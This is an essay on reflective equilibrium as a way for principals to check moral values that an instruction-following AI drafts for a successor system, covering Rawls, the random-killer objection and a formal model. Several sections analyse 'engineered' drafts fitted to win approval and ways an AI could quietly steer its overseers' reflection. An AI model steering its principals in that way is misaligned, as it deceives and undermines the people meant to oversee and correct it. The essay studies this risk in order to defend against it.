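# Reflective equilibrium as a check on values proposed by AI

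## How an AI's proposed values can be tested against people's own judgments

Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which moral views to hold. A person starts from her moral judgments about particular cases, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises the judgments or the principles wherever they conflict, until they fit. The American political philosopher John Rawls named the method in 1971, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Because the method doesn't require people to agree on a list of moral truths first, they can also use it to test moral proposals from someone else, including an AI.

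An AI's principals, the people whose instructions it follows, might ask it to draft values for a later system they plan to build, which will act with less supervision. The present AI is instruction-following, meaning that its developers built it to do what its principals ask and not to act on values of its own. The draft would contain some general principles, an account of which principle gives way when two conflict, and verdicts on sample cases. The principals would then have to accept, amend or reject it.

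People could write the values themselves, but they are bad at stating their objectives in full. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an artificial agent that was trained to score highly in the racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Gabriel warns that, on a larger scale, the best way to meet an objective that is almost right can still be disastrous.

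Researchers have tried to avoid choosing values themselves by having machines infer them from human behavior, using either the example of a moral expert or large collections of people's choices. Gabriel replies that the moral question remains in another form, because someone still has to decide who the expert is and whose behavior belongs in the data, and people can be mistaken in both what they do and what they believe. An AI that can state principles and argue for them seems better suited to drafting them. It could work through far more cases than a committee could, and point out where the people it works for contradict themselves.

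But the principals still have to judge the result, and they have no ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answers to score it against. Nobody can test a list of values the way engineers test a bridge, by loading it until it bends. Philosophers do not even agree on what would make such a list correct. One standard is moral truth, if there is such a thing. Another is what the principals would endorse after reflection that nobody had steered. (Gabriel leans toward fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the search for a true theory.) Here, a proposal is correct if it meets whichever of the two standards is in use.

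### From rules of logic to principles of justice

Goodman (1955) described the idea behind reflective equilibrium before it had that name. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, he asked what justifies predicting the future from the past, and he approached the question through deductive logic. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows valid rules, and Goodman argued that the rules are valid because they match the deductions we actually make and accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. He granted that this is circular but called the circle "virtuous", since in his view the agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification that either needs. Rules can also correct usage, which he illustrated with definitions. We accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales, against common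 usage, because it is more convenient or serves theory better.

Critics objected to this because many people commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and a rule that allowed the fallacy would fit their practice rather well. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, responded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003), the predecessor of the current entry. He proposed a more generous reading of Goodman, on which the rules must also fit the standards that logicians have worked out for good inference. People can then use those standards to judge some of their own habits to be errors.

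Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, applied the same back-and-forth to ethics. He replaced accepted inferences with considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person makes while informed, calm and with no stake in the outcome. He sets these conditions because ignorance, strong emotion and self-interest are common causes of mistakes. His examples of firm considered judgments are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He calls these "provisional fixed points" because any theory of justice ought to fit them, though even they are open to revision. He thinks we are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, and there he looks to principles for guidance.

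A principle here is a general moral claim that yields verdicts on many cases. Rawls derived his principles of justice from an imagined agreement among people who do not know what place in society they will occupy. When the outcome of that agreement conflicted with a considered judgment, he could either change the terms of the agreement or withdraw the judgment. He expected this back-and-forth revision to reach an equilibrium in which principles and judgments coincide, though a new case or argument could upset it.

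Rawls would also let people discard the judgments they make with hesitation. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this is a mistake. In Knight's example, two principles, P and Q, apply to the same ten cases. A person agrees with P on all ten, but with little confidence, and agrees with Q on one, with complete confidence. If she discards her hesitant judgments before she starts, Q wins by one match to none, and she never weighs her ten weak agreements against her one strong one.

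The dispute over whether to drop hesitant judgments matters a good deal for values that an AI drafts for a successor, since many of the questions the successor would face are new. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the ethics of generative AI as an example of a topic on which a person may have no prior judgments. Principals who drop their hesitant judgments about AI may have very little left to check the draft against, while those who keep them are checking it against opinions that a competent argument could shift.

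### The narrow test and the wide test

Rawls saw that the method could be understood in two ways, which he later called narrow and wide. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that match her existing judgments, apart from minor discrepancies, and ends up with a tidier version of what she thought before. In the narrow test of an AI's draft, the principals check whether the proposal fits their initial judgments, meaning the considered judgments they held before seeing it, and allow only small corrections to those judgments.

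Even the narrow procedure can change people's judgments in surprising ways after a few comparisons between cases. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people begin by thinking that age, like race, should make no difference to who gets treatment. Going through cases, they may notice that everyone ages while nobody changes race. A health service that treats people differently at different ages over their whole lives therefore need not create inequality between persons. Some conclude that rationing by age is acceptable under certain conditions, but that rationing by race never is.

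The narrow test, however, mainly shows that the AI has described its principals well. Rawls compares the work to that of a linguist who writes down the rules behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Daniels adds that once the linguist has the rules, nobody asks whether the speaker ought to have that grammar, whereas in ethics we want to know whether people ought to hold the principles they do. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a libertarian can each reach a different narrow equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt's complaint that the method amounts to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The complaint seems about right for the narrow version, and it is one form of a wider objection that beliefs can cohere with one another and still be false.

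Rawls thought moral philosophy should concern itself with the more ambitious version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Her sense of justice may or may not change radically as a result. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (2010) held that considering only judgments and principles helps make the problem of justification in ethics intractable, unless one grants the judgments a privileged status. He added a third element, background theories, which come from outside the moral question, for example from psychology, evolutionary biology or the philosophy of personal identity. A background theory bears on which judgments or principles deserve trust, provided it has some support of its own. In the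 wide test, the principals weigh rival principles, arguments and background theories before deciding on a proposal, and every judgment is open to revision.

Nobody can carry out the wide test in full. Rawls doubted that the idea of "all" relevant arguments was even well defined, and in practice he compared his theory with a few familiar rivals. Principals will likewise see only some of the arguments. They will also see them in a particular order, and Rawls allowed that the course of reflection may affect where a person ends up. An AI that drafts the proposal is an obvious source of these arguments too, since it can produce them faster than the principals can.

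Catherine Elgin, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, would limit revision by giving initially plausible commitments a presumption in their favor. She worries that a set of beliefs may be coherent only because someone has left out whatever counts against it. Michael DePaul disagrees. He calls a version of the method conservative if the strength of a person's initial commitments settles every revision, and Knight reports his remark that, once those commitments are known, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, which DePaul and Knight prefer, reflection can overturn any initial judgment, however firm. Experience can too, and Knight allows that a film about lives unlike one's own may properly change one's moral view. The narrow test is close to the conservative version, and principals could hand most of it to software. They cannot hand over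 the wide test in the same way, because it depends on which views they themselves finally settle on.

It also matters that the principles come from an AI, since in most of the literature on reflective equilibrium a philosopher builds up her own view. People who receive a draft are more like a person Rawls describes, who is shown an appealing account of his own sense of justice and changes his judgments to suit it, although it did not fit them exactly. Rawls thinks this is especially likely if the person finds an explanation of the mismatch that undermines his confidence in the old judgment, and if the new account gives a verdict he can now accept. Such an explanation is a debunking argument, which holds that a judgment deserves no trust because of what caused it. Rawls describes this process as a normal part of reflection, and often it is, but a capable AI could supply both the explanation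 and the replacement verdict.

### Equal welfare and the patient

To illustrate the difference between the tests, we can imagine an AI proposing that the later system count all welfare equally, including the welfare of AI systems. On the usual utilitarian reading, small gains to many can add up to more than a large loss to one, so the proposal implies that a hospital may sacrifice a patient if doing so benefits enough copies of an AI. The principals firmly believe that it may not, and they believed this before they saw the draft.

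The proposal fails the narrow test because the conflict is too large for a small correction, and the test gives the principals no reason to give up a firm judgment. But the AI could resubmit the draft with a clause that forbids sacrificing patients for the sake of AI systems, and the new version would pass.

The wide test leaves the outcome open. The principals would have to consider whether AI systems have welfare at all, and whether a thousand identical copies count as a thousand beneficiaries or as something closer to one, which depends on questions of personal identity. They would hear arguments for rival principles, such as one that gives each patient a right no total of benefits can outweigh. They would also hear the debunking argument that their judgment may reflect bias, since they are human, any of them could one day be the patient, and people tend to favor their own kind. This argument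 has some force even on Rawls's terms, because considered judgments are supposed to come from people with nothing to gain. The principals could reach equilibrium either by keeping their judgment and rejecting the proposal, or by accepting equal welfare and concluding that their judgment was a prejudice.

### Correct, mistaken and engineered proposals

Whether the principals should trust a pass depends on how the draft was chosen. The draft may be correct, or it may be an honest mistake, a wrong proposal that the AI believes is right. In the hospital case, the AI might have a faulty theory of identity and wrongly count each copy as a separate beneficiary. The draft may also be engineered, meaning that the AI or its training process selected it because it will pass the check, whether or not it is correct. The version with the added clause about patients would be engineered if the AI added the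 clause only because the principals had balked.

Someone can engineer a proposal for approval without a hostile plan, for example by having the AI write many drafts and keeping the one the principals are most likely to approve. The text of a draft does not reveal its origin, since the same sentence about protecting patients could come from sound moral reasoning or from a good prediction of what the readers want. An engineered proposal can even be correct by luck.

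Any check on such drafts can accept an incorrect proposal (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). If equal welfare is the correct view, the narrow test produced a false rejection in the hospital case, and accepting the amended draft would be a false pass.

A pass tells the principals something only if correct proposals pass more often than the others do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. In its odds form, for correct against engineered proposals, it reads:

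odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of correct proposals ÷ pass rate of engineered proposals)

Suppose the principals begin with even odds, 1 to 1, between a correct proposal and an engineered one. (This calculation counts an engineered proposal that happens to be correct as correct, and leaves out honest mistakes.) Sensible people sometimes balk at a correct view, so assume that correct proposals pass 90 percent of the time. If engineered proposals pass 30 percent of the time, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. A pass therefore raises the odds to 3 to 1, which is 75 percent confidence that the proposal is correct. The table adds two worse cases and shows what the principals could infer from a failure in each. The figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

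| Engineered proposals pass | Ratio | Confidence that a proposal is correct after a pass | The same after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.91 | about 48% | about 91% |

If engineered proposals pass 90 percent of the time, as correct ones do, the check is useless, because its result doesn't change the principals' odds that a proposal is correct. If engineered proposals pass 99 percent of the time, a pass counts slightly against a proposal. Out of 100 correct and 100 engineered proposals, 90 correct and 99 engineered ones would pass, so correct ones would be a minority of those that pass. Principals who discarded the 11 failures would be discarding 10 correct proposals and one engineered one.

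The result also depends on the starting odds. If the principals think an engineered draft is nine times as likely as a correct one, a pass with a ratio of 3 raises the odds that the draft is correct to only 1 to 3, or 25 percent. A second test may add less than they hope. Two tests with a ratio of 3 each would raise even odds to 9 to 1, but only if an engineered draft that has passed one test is no more likely than any other engineered draft to pass the other. A draft that the AI has fitted to one group of people will probably pass both, because the same people run them.

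An AI's honest mistakes pass the check only when they happen to agree with what the principals already think or can survive their scrutiny, and nothing pushes that rate upward as optimizing for approval would. The same check could therefore let through, for example, 30 percent of honest mistakes and 99 percent of proposals engineered to pass, so a good record of catching honest mistakes is weak evidence that it will catch the engineered proposals.

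Engineered proposals can achieve a high pass rate in both the narrow and wide tests, but in different ways. In the narrow test, the principals' initial judgments stay nearly fixed, so an AI that knows them can write a draft to match. The wide test is harder because the draft has to stand up against rival principles and objections, but the principals' judgments can change, and an AI that takes part in the discussion can help to change them. In either test, the principals cannot work out the pass rates from their own decisions, because they know which drafts they accepted but not how many of those were engineered. To learn that, they would need the ground truth they lack, or evidence from settings where a researcher knows the right answer, or has planted a wrong one, and can count how often people are taken in.

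## The random killer: a coherent set of values that is wrong

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the view that people have a moral duty to kill at random from time to time. Hardly anyone would call that view correct, so the case is a good test of whether reflective equilibrium can let through plainly wrong values.

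Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, describes the steps. A person in a crowd judges that she has a duty to kill a few random people there, and she later makes the same judgment in two other crowds. She then looks for a principle that explains all three judgments and settles on the principle that anyone in any crowd has a duty to kill a few random people there. This principle implies each of her judgments, so she has nothing left to revise and has reached equilibrium.

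The random killer's judgments can meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgments. She may know the relevant facts, feel calm, have nothing to gain and be quite certain. The conditions concern only the circumstances in which she judges, not the content of her judgments.

Knight (2017), in a chapter also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes the argument that Kelly and McGrath build on this. Suppose a person follows the method impeccably if she starts from all and only her considered judgments and reaches wide equilibrium without making a mistake. Some considered judgments have no rational credibility at all. Someone could therefore follow the method impeccably and end up with unreasonable views, which Kelly and McGrath regard as a good objection to any method.

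The case shows that principles and judgments can fit together without either being reasonable, let alone true. A check that uses reflective equilibrium can therefore pass values that are wrong. The case doesn't show how often this would happen, because Kelly and McGrath invented the killer and did not count how many people reason as she does. It also doesn't show that she would keep her judgment after hearing the arguments against it.

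Richard Brandt raised this worry in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his objection that nobody has given a reason to think a person's "initial credence levels" correspond to "credibilities". Credence is how strongly she believes something, and credibility is how strongly it deserves to be believed. If none of her starting beliefs has any credibility, making them fit together produces only a coherent fiction.

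Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, accept part of this. They think coherence can strengthen credibility that beliefs already have from another source, but cannot create it. Similarly, two witnesses whose stories agree support each other only if each has some tendency to report what happened. They reply to Brandt that a normal person's sense of what is credible matches real credibility reasonably well, and that everyone except a skeptic about justification must assume this. They leave open how much credibility the starting beliefs need.

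Their assumption seems safe for the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust, which people have long debated and lived with. It is much less safe for a judgment about whether copies of an AI count separately, because people have had little chance to discover their mistakes about that. DePaul's dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, answers Brandt differently, arguing that the method is the only rational one but not that it guarantees truth. Even if that is right, people who rely on the method still need to know how often it fails.

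### False passes in probability

With the random killer, critics can appeal only to our shared certainty that she is wrong. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) challenge Goodman's account of justification with examples that include the gambler's fallacy, an error about chance that mathematics can show to be wrong. They argue that many people commit the fallacy and would endorse the rule behind it if someone put it to them.

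Their best example comes from the 1874 edition of Henry Coppée's logic textbook, *Elements of Logic*. Coppée wrote that if one face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow until they "approach very near to certainty". He had been professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, a post Goodman later held.

They also describe experiments in which psychologists gave people data like these and asked whether a treatment worked:

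| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

The treatment made no difference, since 87.5 percent of patients recovered both with it (581 of 664) and without it (287 of 328). Many people nevertheless said that it helped, and often pointed to the 581 cures. They were also prepared to endorse the rule they seemed to be using, that if one thing often follows another, the first makes the second more likely.

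Stich and Nisbett concede that some of their examples are anecdotal, and that some of the studies give little evidence about whether people explicitly accept the rules behind their inferences. Coppée taught his rule, so he did accept it, but his case alone doesn't show how common such acceptance is.

A defender of Goodman can reply that these rules are not in *stable* equilibrium, because a teacher could show people that the rules conflict with their other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett anticipate this reply and do not deny that instruction often works. Beisbart and Brun appeal to expert standards, here probability theory, as Daniels did in Goodman's defense. They also note that many people who once found the fallacy attractive have corrected themselves.

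That is a good reply for anyone who knows and accepts probability theory. But the theory was about two centuries old when Coppée's book appeared, and he was a professional who had thought about the subject. Ethics is in an even worse position, because it has no theory that people can check against records of dice and cards.

The fallacy may also explain how a bad rule can look sound. Stich and Nisbett note that someone waiting for a working elevator is right to think that the longer she has waited, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds. They suspect that the gambler applies this rule to a case it does not cover. A moral principle drafted by an AI could likewise fit every case its readers know well but fail in the new cases they wanted it for.

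### Whether wider reflection would remove the judgment

Knight thinks Kelly and McGrath focus so much on the killer's starting point that they leave out most of the method. He grants that narrow reflective equilibrium might leave her judgment in place, but finds it extremely likely that the wide version would remove a judgment with no rational credibility. In an earlier paper, Knight also counts other people's beliefs among the things that clear away prejudice, and nearly everyone would disagree with the killer.

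How much this helps depends on what else she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an argument or theory affects the equilibrium only if it persuades the person. If she also thinks that a stranger who killed her would wrong her, and that she is no more important than the stranger, she already has grounds for giving up her principle. But if her whole moral outlook supports the killing, her beliefs give her much less reason to accept the objections. Knight's claim is plausible for people with mostly ordinary judgments, but he offers no data for it.

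She might also defend herself with a background theory, for instance that killing in crowds prevents some disaster. Daniels requires such a theory to have independent support, which excludes this defense if she believes in the disaster only because she feels a duty to kill. But if she believes in it on other grounds, however poor, the requirement does not rule it out.

Edward defends reflective equilibrium by appealing to Rawls's conditions for using it. Someone who thinks that people ought to use the method, and that it requires calm judgment, has a reason not to recommend killings that would keep everyone frightened. This argument counts against a duty to kill in every crowd, but Kelly and McGrath's killer believes only in *occasional* killing, which would leave people plenty of calm time for moral reflection. Edward also asks whether evil principles for very unusual situations might still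 pass the test.

Knight adds that the killer held her view from the start, so the method did not lead her to it, and any complaint should be about the life that shaped her view. This may defend the method as a way to form beliefs, but not as a check on values, because a check that passes bad values is defective whether or not it produced them.

Knight's last reply concerns Kelly and McGrath's comparison with science. They say that if a person with baseless opinions about fruit flies studied the flies by the best scientific methods, the opinions would normally disappear, and any that survived would no longer be unreasonable. Knight imagines a student who believes that God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years, and that religion obliges her to disregard all evidence to the contrary. Scientific training need not make her views reasonable either. He concludes that science and reflective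 equilibrium are both fallible but still do better than the alternatives. Knight's comparison is not quite fair, because a student who disregards evidence is hardly following scientific method impeccably, while the killer could listen to every objection with an open mind and find none convincing.

Beisbart and Brun think it unreasonable to expect good results from arbitrary starting points. They add that some starting points may lead to no equilibrium at all, in which case the method has justified nothing. They also warn that equilibrium could be too easy to reach, since a person who could revise her judgments without limit could pick any theory she liked and adapt every judgment to it. They propose that revisions must not change the subject, so that a view on which promises have no moral force, for example, would hardly count as a theory of promises. This restriction is loose, because in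 the hospital case, people who keep their judgment about the patient and people who discard it as prejudice are still talking about the same subject.

### Filtering judgments in advance

One could try to repair the method by admitting only judgments for which a person has evidence, which would bar the killer's judgment at the start. Knight objects that this would exclude far too much. His example is the judgment that no fellow citizen should starve if it is avoidable. Starvation causes pain and death, but those facts alone do not establish that anyone ought to prevent it. Requiring evidence would therefore exclude this judgment along with the killer's.

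A weaker filter would remove only errors, but people disagree about what counts as an error. The philosopher Kenneth Walden argues that we cannot fix such standards before the inquiry that uses them. Knight agrees, and wants to settle these questions during reflection, while considering all the relevant theories.

They are right about the filter, because principals who could already tell good moral judgments from bad ones could apply that knowledge directly to an AI's proposal and skip the rest of the procedure. But their argument shows only why the method cannot exclude the killer at the start, not that it will correct her later.

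### Equilibrium without justification

T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, avoids the objection by claiming less for the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without concluding that she is justified in accepting the resulting principles. When her conclusions differ from ours, he would have us look for where our reasoning diverged. She may have started with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each point of difference, we ask which of us decided better and whether we should change our own minds.

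This gives the result most people want in the killer's case, because we can trace her conclusion back to her first judgment about a crowd and reject that judgment. But we rely on our own judgments to do this, and it is hard to see what else we could rely on. When principals check a proposal, the equilibrium being examined is their own, and they may have nobody outside it to make the comparison. They could at least record which judgments they changed, when, and at whose suggestion, so that other people could ask them Scanlon's questions later.

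### Two meanings of "correct"

If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, the killer's values pass the check but are wrong, and passing is only fallible evidence that a set of values is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the judgments that went into the equilibrium track the truth. Some moral realists, such as David Brink, think reflective equilibrium can provide such evidence.

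Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that we should use the method to discover independent facts. He thinks it is appropriate only where we can explain why the right answers should stay close to people's judgments. We can explain this for grammar, because speakers have to know how to use their language to communicate. English speakers could not all be so wrong that the true grammar of English was the one in a German textbook. Rawls's political principles have a similar rationale, since institutions collapse if their citizens find them unreasonable. Quantum electrodynamics, by contrast, did not have to feel natural to be right, so the physicists who developed it did not try to fit anyone's intuitions.

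Beisbart and Brun's version of reflective equilibrium also rewards theories for being simple or easy to apply, and they accept that some of these virtues may have no connection with truth. In ethics, they say, we might adopt a less accurate principle because it is easier to apply. That is defensible if the method aims at understanding a subject, as they say it does. But for a realist, who wants the true moral theory, the neatness of an AI's draft might be very little reason to accept it.

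If "correct" instead means what the principals would endorse after reflecting without being steered, then passing the check is part of what makes a proposal correct, much as speakers' agreement helps make a sentence grammatical. Rawls took a similar view when he called the search for reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths.

On this standard, if the killer would still endorse her principle after full and unsteered reflection, it is correct for her, and she is no longer an example of a false pass. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the standard. Its defenders can reply that almost no real person would endorse her principle after such reflection. That is probably true, but it means the standard rejects her principle for other people only because of a fact about human psychology.

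Under the endorsement standard, nobody can fault the result by pointing to a moral fact that the principals have missed, so the main question is whether someone steered them. Steering a person's reflection means choosing the arguments, the examples or their order because of where they will lead her. Principals whom an AI had steered into accepting equal welfare might feel just as convinced as principals who had reached that view by themselves, so they would need evidence about how the AI took part to know which had happened. Such evidence matters less directly under the realist standard, since someone could steer a person toward the truth.

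Even here, passing the check in practice does not guarantee that the values are correct, because principals have limited time. Their verdict after a few weeks is only evidence of what they would endorse after thinking for much longer.

### More than one equilibrium

Two people can follow the method equally well and still reach different conclusions, because they started from different judgments, hold different background theories or weigh theoretical virtues differently. Stich argues in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that the method therefore cannot settle which of several ways of thinking we should adopt.

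A single person may also be able to reach several equilibria because, as Rawls allowed, which one she reaches can depend on the course of her reflection. Beisbart and Brun explain that nobody can work through every possible order of revisions, so she has to decide which conflict to resolve first. She may also face a tie between positions that do equally well overall. Beisbart and Brun think something similar happens in physics, where rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics each do better by some standards and worse by others.

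In the hospital case, the order in which the principals consider the arguments could decide the outcome. If they first conclude that identical copies of an AI count as one beneficiary, they would have little reason left to give up their judgment about the patient. If they start with the argument that this judgment is a bias, they might discard it and then treat the question about copies as a detail to settle later.

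Defenders of the method do not find this very troubling. Scanlon says that if we examine two equilibria and can fault neither, we should conclude that both are justified, which is a form of pluralism and no less objective than ranking one above the other. Beisbart and Brun point out that, on almost any theory of justification, people with different evidence can be justified in holding incompatible beliefs. There may also be fewer equilibria than critics suppose, since learning that someone else has reached a different one is a reason to reconsider one's own. Researchers can use formal models to study how strongly starting points determine the outcome.

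These are reasonable defenses of reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, but principals have to choose one set of values for the successor. Suppose there is a moral truth, and honest reflection is equally likely to lead them to any of four equilibria that contradict one another. At most one of the four can be true, so their chance of reaching the truth is at most 25 percent, however carefully they reflect.

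On the endorsement standard, "what the principals would endorse" no longer picks out a single answer. We could count all four equilibria as correct, or only the parts they share. If all four count, an AI that knew where each order of discussion led could choose among them by deciding which question to raise first. It could do this without making a false statement or a bad argument. The result would not count as a false pass, even though the AI would have made the choice that the principals believed was theirs.

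## A computer model of how principles and judgments are adjusted

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify how much a principle must explain before it may overturn a judgment, or how far a person may move from her initial views. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules that a computer can follow, so they had to answer both questions with numbers. Their model makes explicit some choices that people usually make without noticing, and that someone else could make for them.

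The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. For the hospital case, the pool might contain "All welfare counts equally", "Each copy of an AI counts as a separate beneficiary" and "The hospital may sacrifice the patient". The model also needs a fixed list of valid inferences, such as the inference from the first two of these sentences to the third.

A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can leave questions open, and her commitments may conflict in ways she has not noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool of sentences. Its content is everything that follows from those principles by the listed inferences.

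Beisbart and colleagues then score each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights (the alphas) cannot be negative and add up to one. Each of the three terms has a maximum of 1.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches the person's current commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds one penalty point, and each implication of the theory that she has not accepted adds 0.3. Account = 1 − (penalty points ÷ n)², where n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

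Faithfulness uses the same formula to compare her current commitments with her initial ones. She gets a penalty point for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones. Because the formula squares the penalty, each further departure lowers faithfulness by more than the last. In a pool of seven sentences, giving up one initial commitment lowers it by 0.02, two by 0.08, and three by 0.18.

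A theory's systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the theory's content)². None of the three terms measures whether a commitment is correct.

### A run with seven sentences

In Beisbart and colleagues' example, sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while sentence s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. Nobody can consistently accept both s1 and s2, because they have opposite implications for s4 and s6. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

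Suppose a person starts by accepting s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, with no view on s1 or s2. She first adopts the theory that scores highest given her commitments, then adopts the commitments that score highest given that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything, a state Beisbart and colleagues call a fixed point. The table shows one of their runs, with the scores calculated from the formulas.

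| Step | What she does | Principles | Commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Fits her commitments to it | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops s3 as a principle | s2 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops s3 as a commitment | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.992 |

In step 3, the theory becomes simpler but no longer explains her commitment to s3, because the weights used here favor the gain in simplicity over the lost explanation. In step 4, she gives up s3 because nothing in her theory supports it. By the end she has also reversed s4. Her five initial commitments were consistent with one another, and she changed these two only because a simpler theory was available.

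In step 1, a theory made up of s1 and s7 scores exactly as high as the one the program chose, and the program breaks the tie at random. Had it picked s1 and s7, she would have ended up accepting s4 and rejecting s6, the reverse of her actual result. If she begins with not-s6 instead of s6, s1 has the highest score, with no tie, so changing one initial judgment is enough to settle which theory she adopts.

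The result also depends on the weights. Step 4 raises the score by only about 0.001, and if faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, she would keep s3 as a commitment that her theory doesn't explain.

### Proofs and larger simulations

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls from one step to the next and that the process always stops. A global optimum is a combination of commitments and theory that no other combination outscores, given the person's initial commitments. They also prove that every global optimum can be reached from some set of initial commitments. They call a global optimum a full equilibrium if the theory also implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Someone can reach a full equilibrium by starting with the commitments it contains.

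Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation on the model, points out that a theory with a single principle always gets the highest possible score for systematicity. If the random killer's principle is in the pool and she starts out accepting it and everything it implies, she scores the maximum of 1, whatever the weights.

A person who improves her position one step at a time can also miss the best combination. Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of initial commitments. The process reached a global optimum in 95 percent of the runs, and 75 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 71 percent of the runs reached a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 percent, 65 percent and about 57 percent.

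Freivogel counts 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments for a very small topic of seven sentences. Each added sentence roughly triples the number of sets of commitments, so forty sentences would allow about 12 billion billion. Beisbart and colleagues concede that their rules require far more computation than people can manage, and suggest letting the person change one commitment at a time.

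In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated four versions of the model over a much wider range of settings and checked how often each reached consistent views, global optima and full equilibria. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform, because the results depended heavily on details such as the size of the pool and the weights. The encouraging percentages from the seven-sentence example are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on a draft of values that covers hundreds of questions.

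### What someone could set in advance

A person who wanted a particular result could get it without breaking any of the model's rules, for instance by adding a sentence to the pool. Suppose the person in the example adds an eighth sentence, s8, which implies s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. She could then adopt s8 as her only principle, keep all five of her initial commitments and score 1, higher than the 0.992 she got with s2. She could do this even if s8 were just her five judgments joined by "and".

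Beisbart and colleagues would exclude complicated principles from the pool, which is sensible, but somebody has to decide which principles are too complicated. If an AI drafts both the principles and the list of questions, it makes that decision. It could also leave out the question about the patient, and then no judgment about the patient would count against its draft.

The list of inferences gives similar control. Equal welfare conflicts with the judgment about the patient only if the list contains the inference connecting them. Without that inference, the principals could accept both and their commitments would look consistent.

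The model can include background theories in the same way. Beisbart and colleagues describe it as a model of narrow reflective equilibrium, but they note that the list could include inferences that are valid only given a background theory. They could also put a background theory into the pool and require everything else to be consistent with it. In the hospital case, a theory of personal identity on which identical copies count as one beneficiary would remove the inference to sacrificing the patient.

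Freivogel thinks this takes the model far beyond the completely narrow version. That seems generous by the standard of the wide test, because whoever supplies the background theory settles it before the principals begin, and it stays fixed throughout.

The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it cannot directly represent a debunking argument, which lowers a person's confidence in a judgment without contradicting it. Beisbart and colleagues say that adding degrees of firmness would be straightforward. According to Freivogel, the model also leaves out judgments that first occur to a person during reflection. Those could be some of the most important judgments for principals facing new questions about AI.

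Finally, someone could choose the weights. Freivogel proves that if faithfulness has no weight, every global optimum consists of a single principle and its consequences. All such combinations tie at the maximum score, so equal welfare scores no higher than random killing. A person's initial commitments would still affect where she ended up, but only because she started from them. This supports Beisbart and colleagues' view that the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative cannot be settled in general, because it depends on the weights. They do not claim to know the right ones.

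### How the narrow test goes wrong

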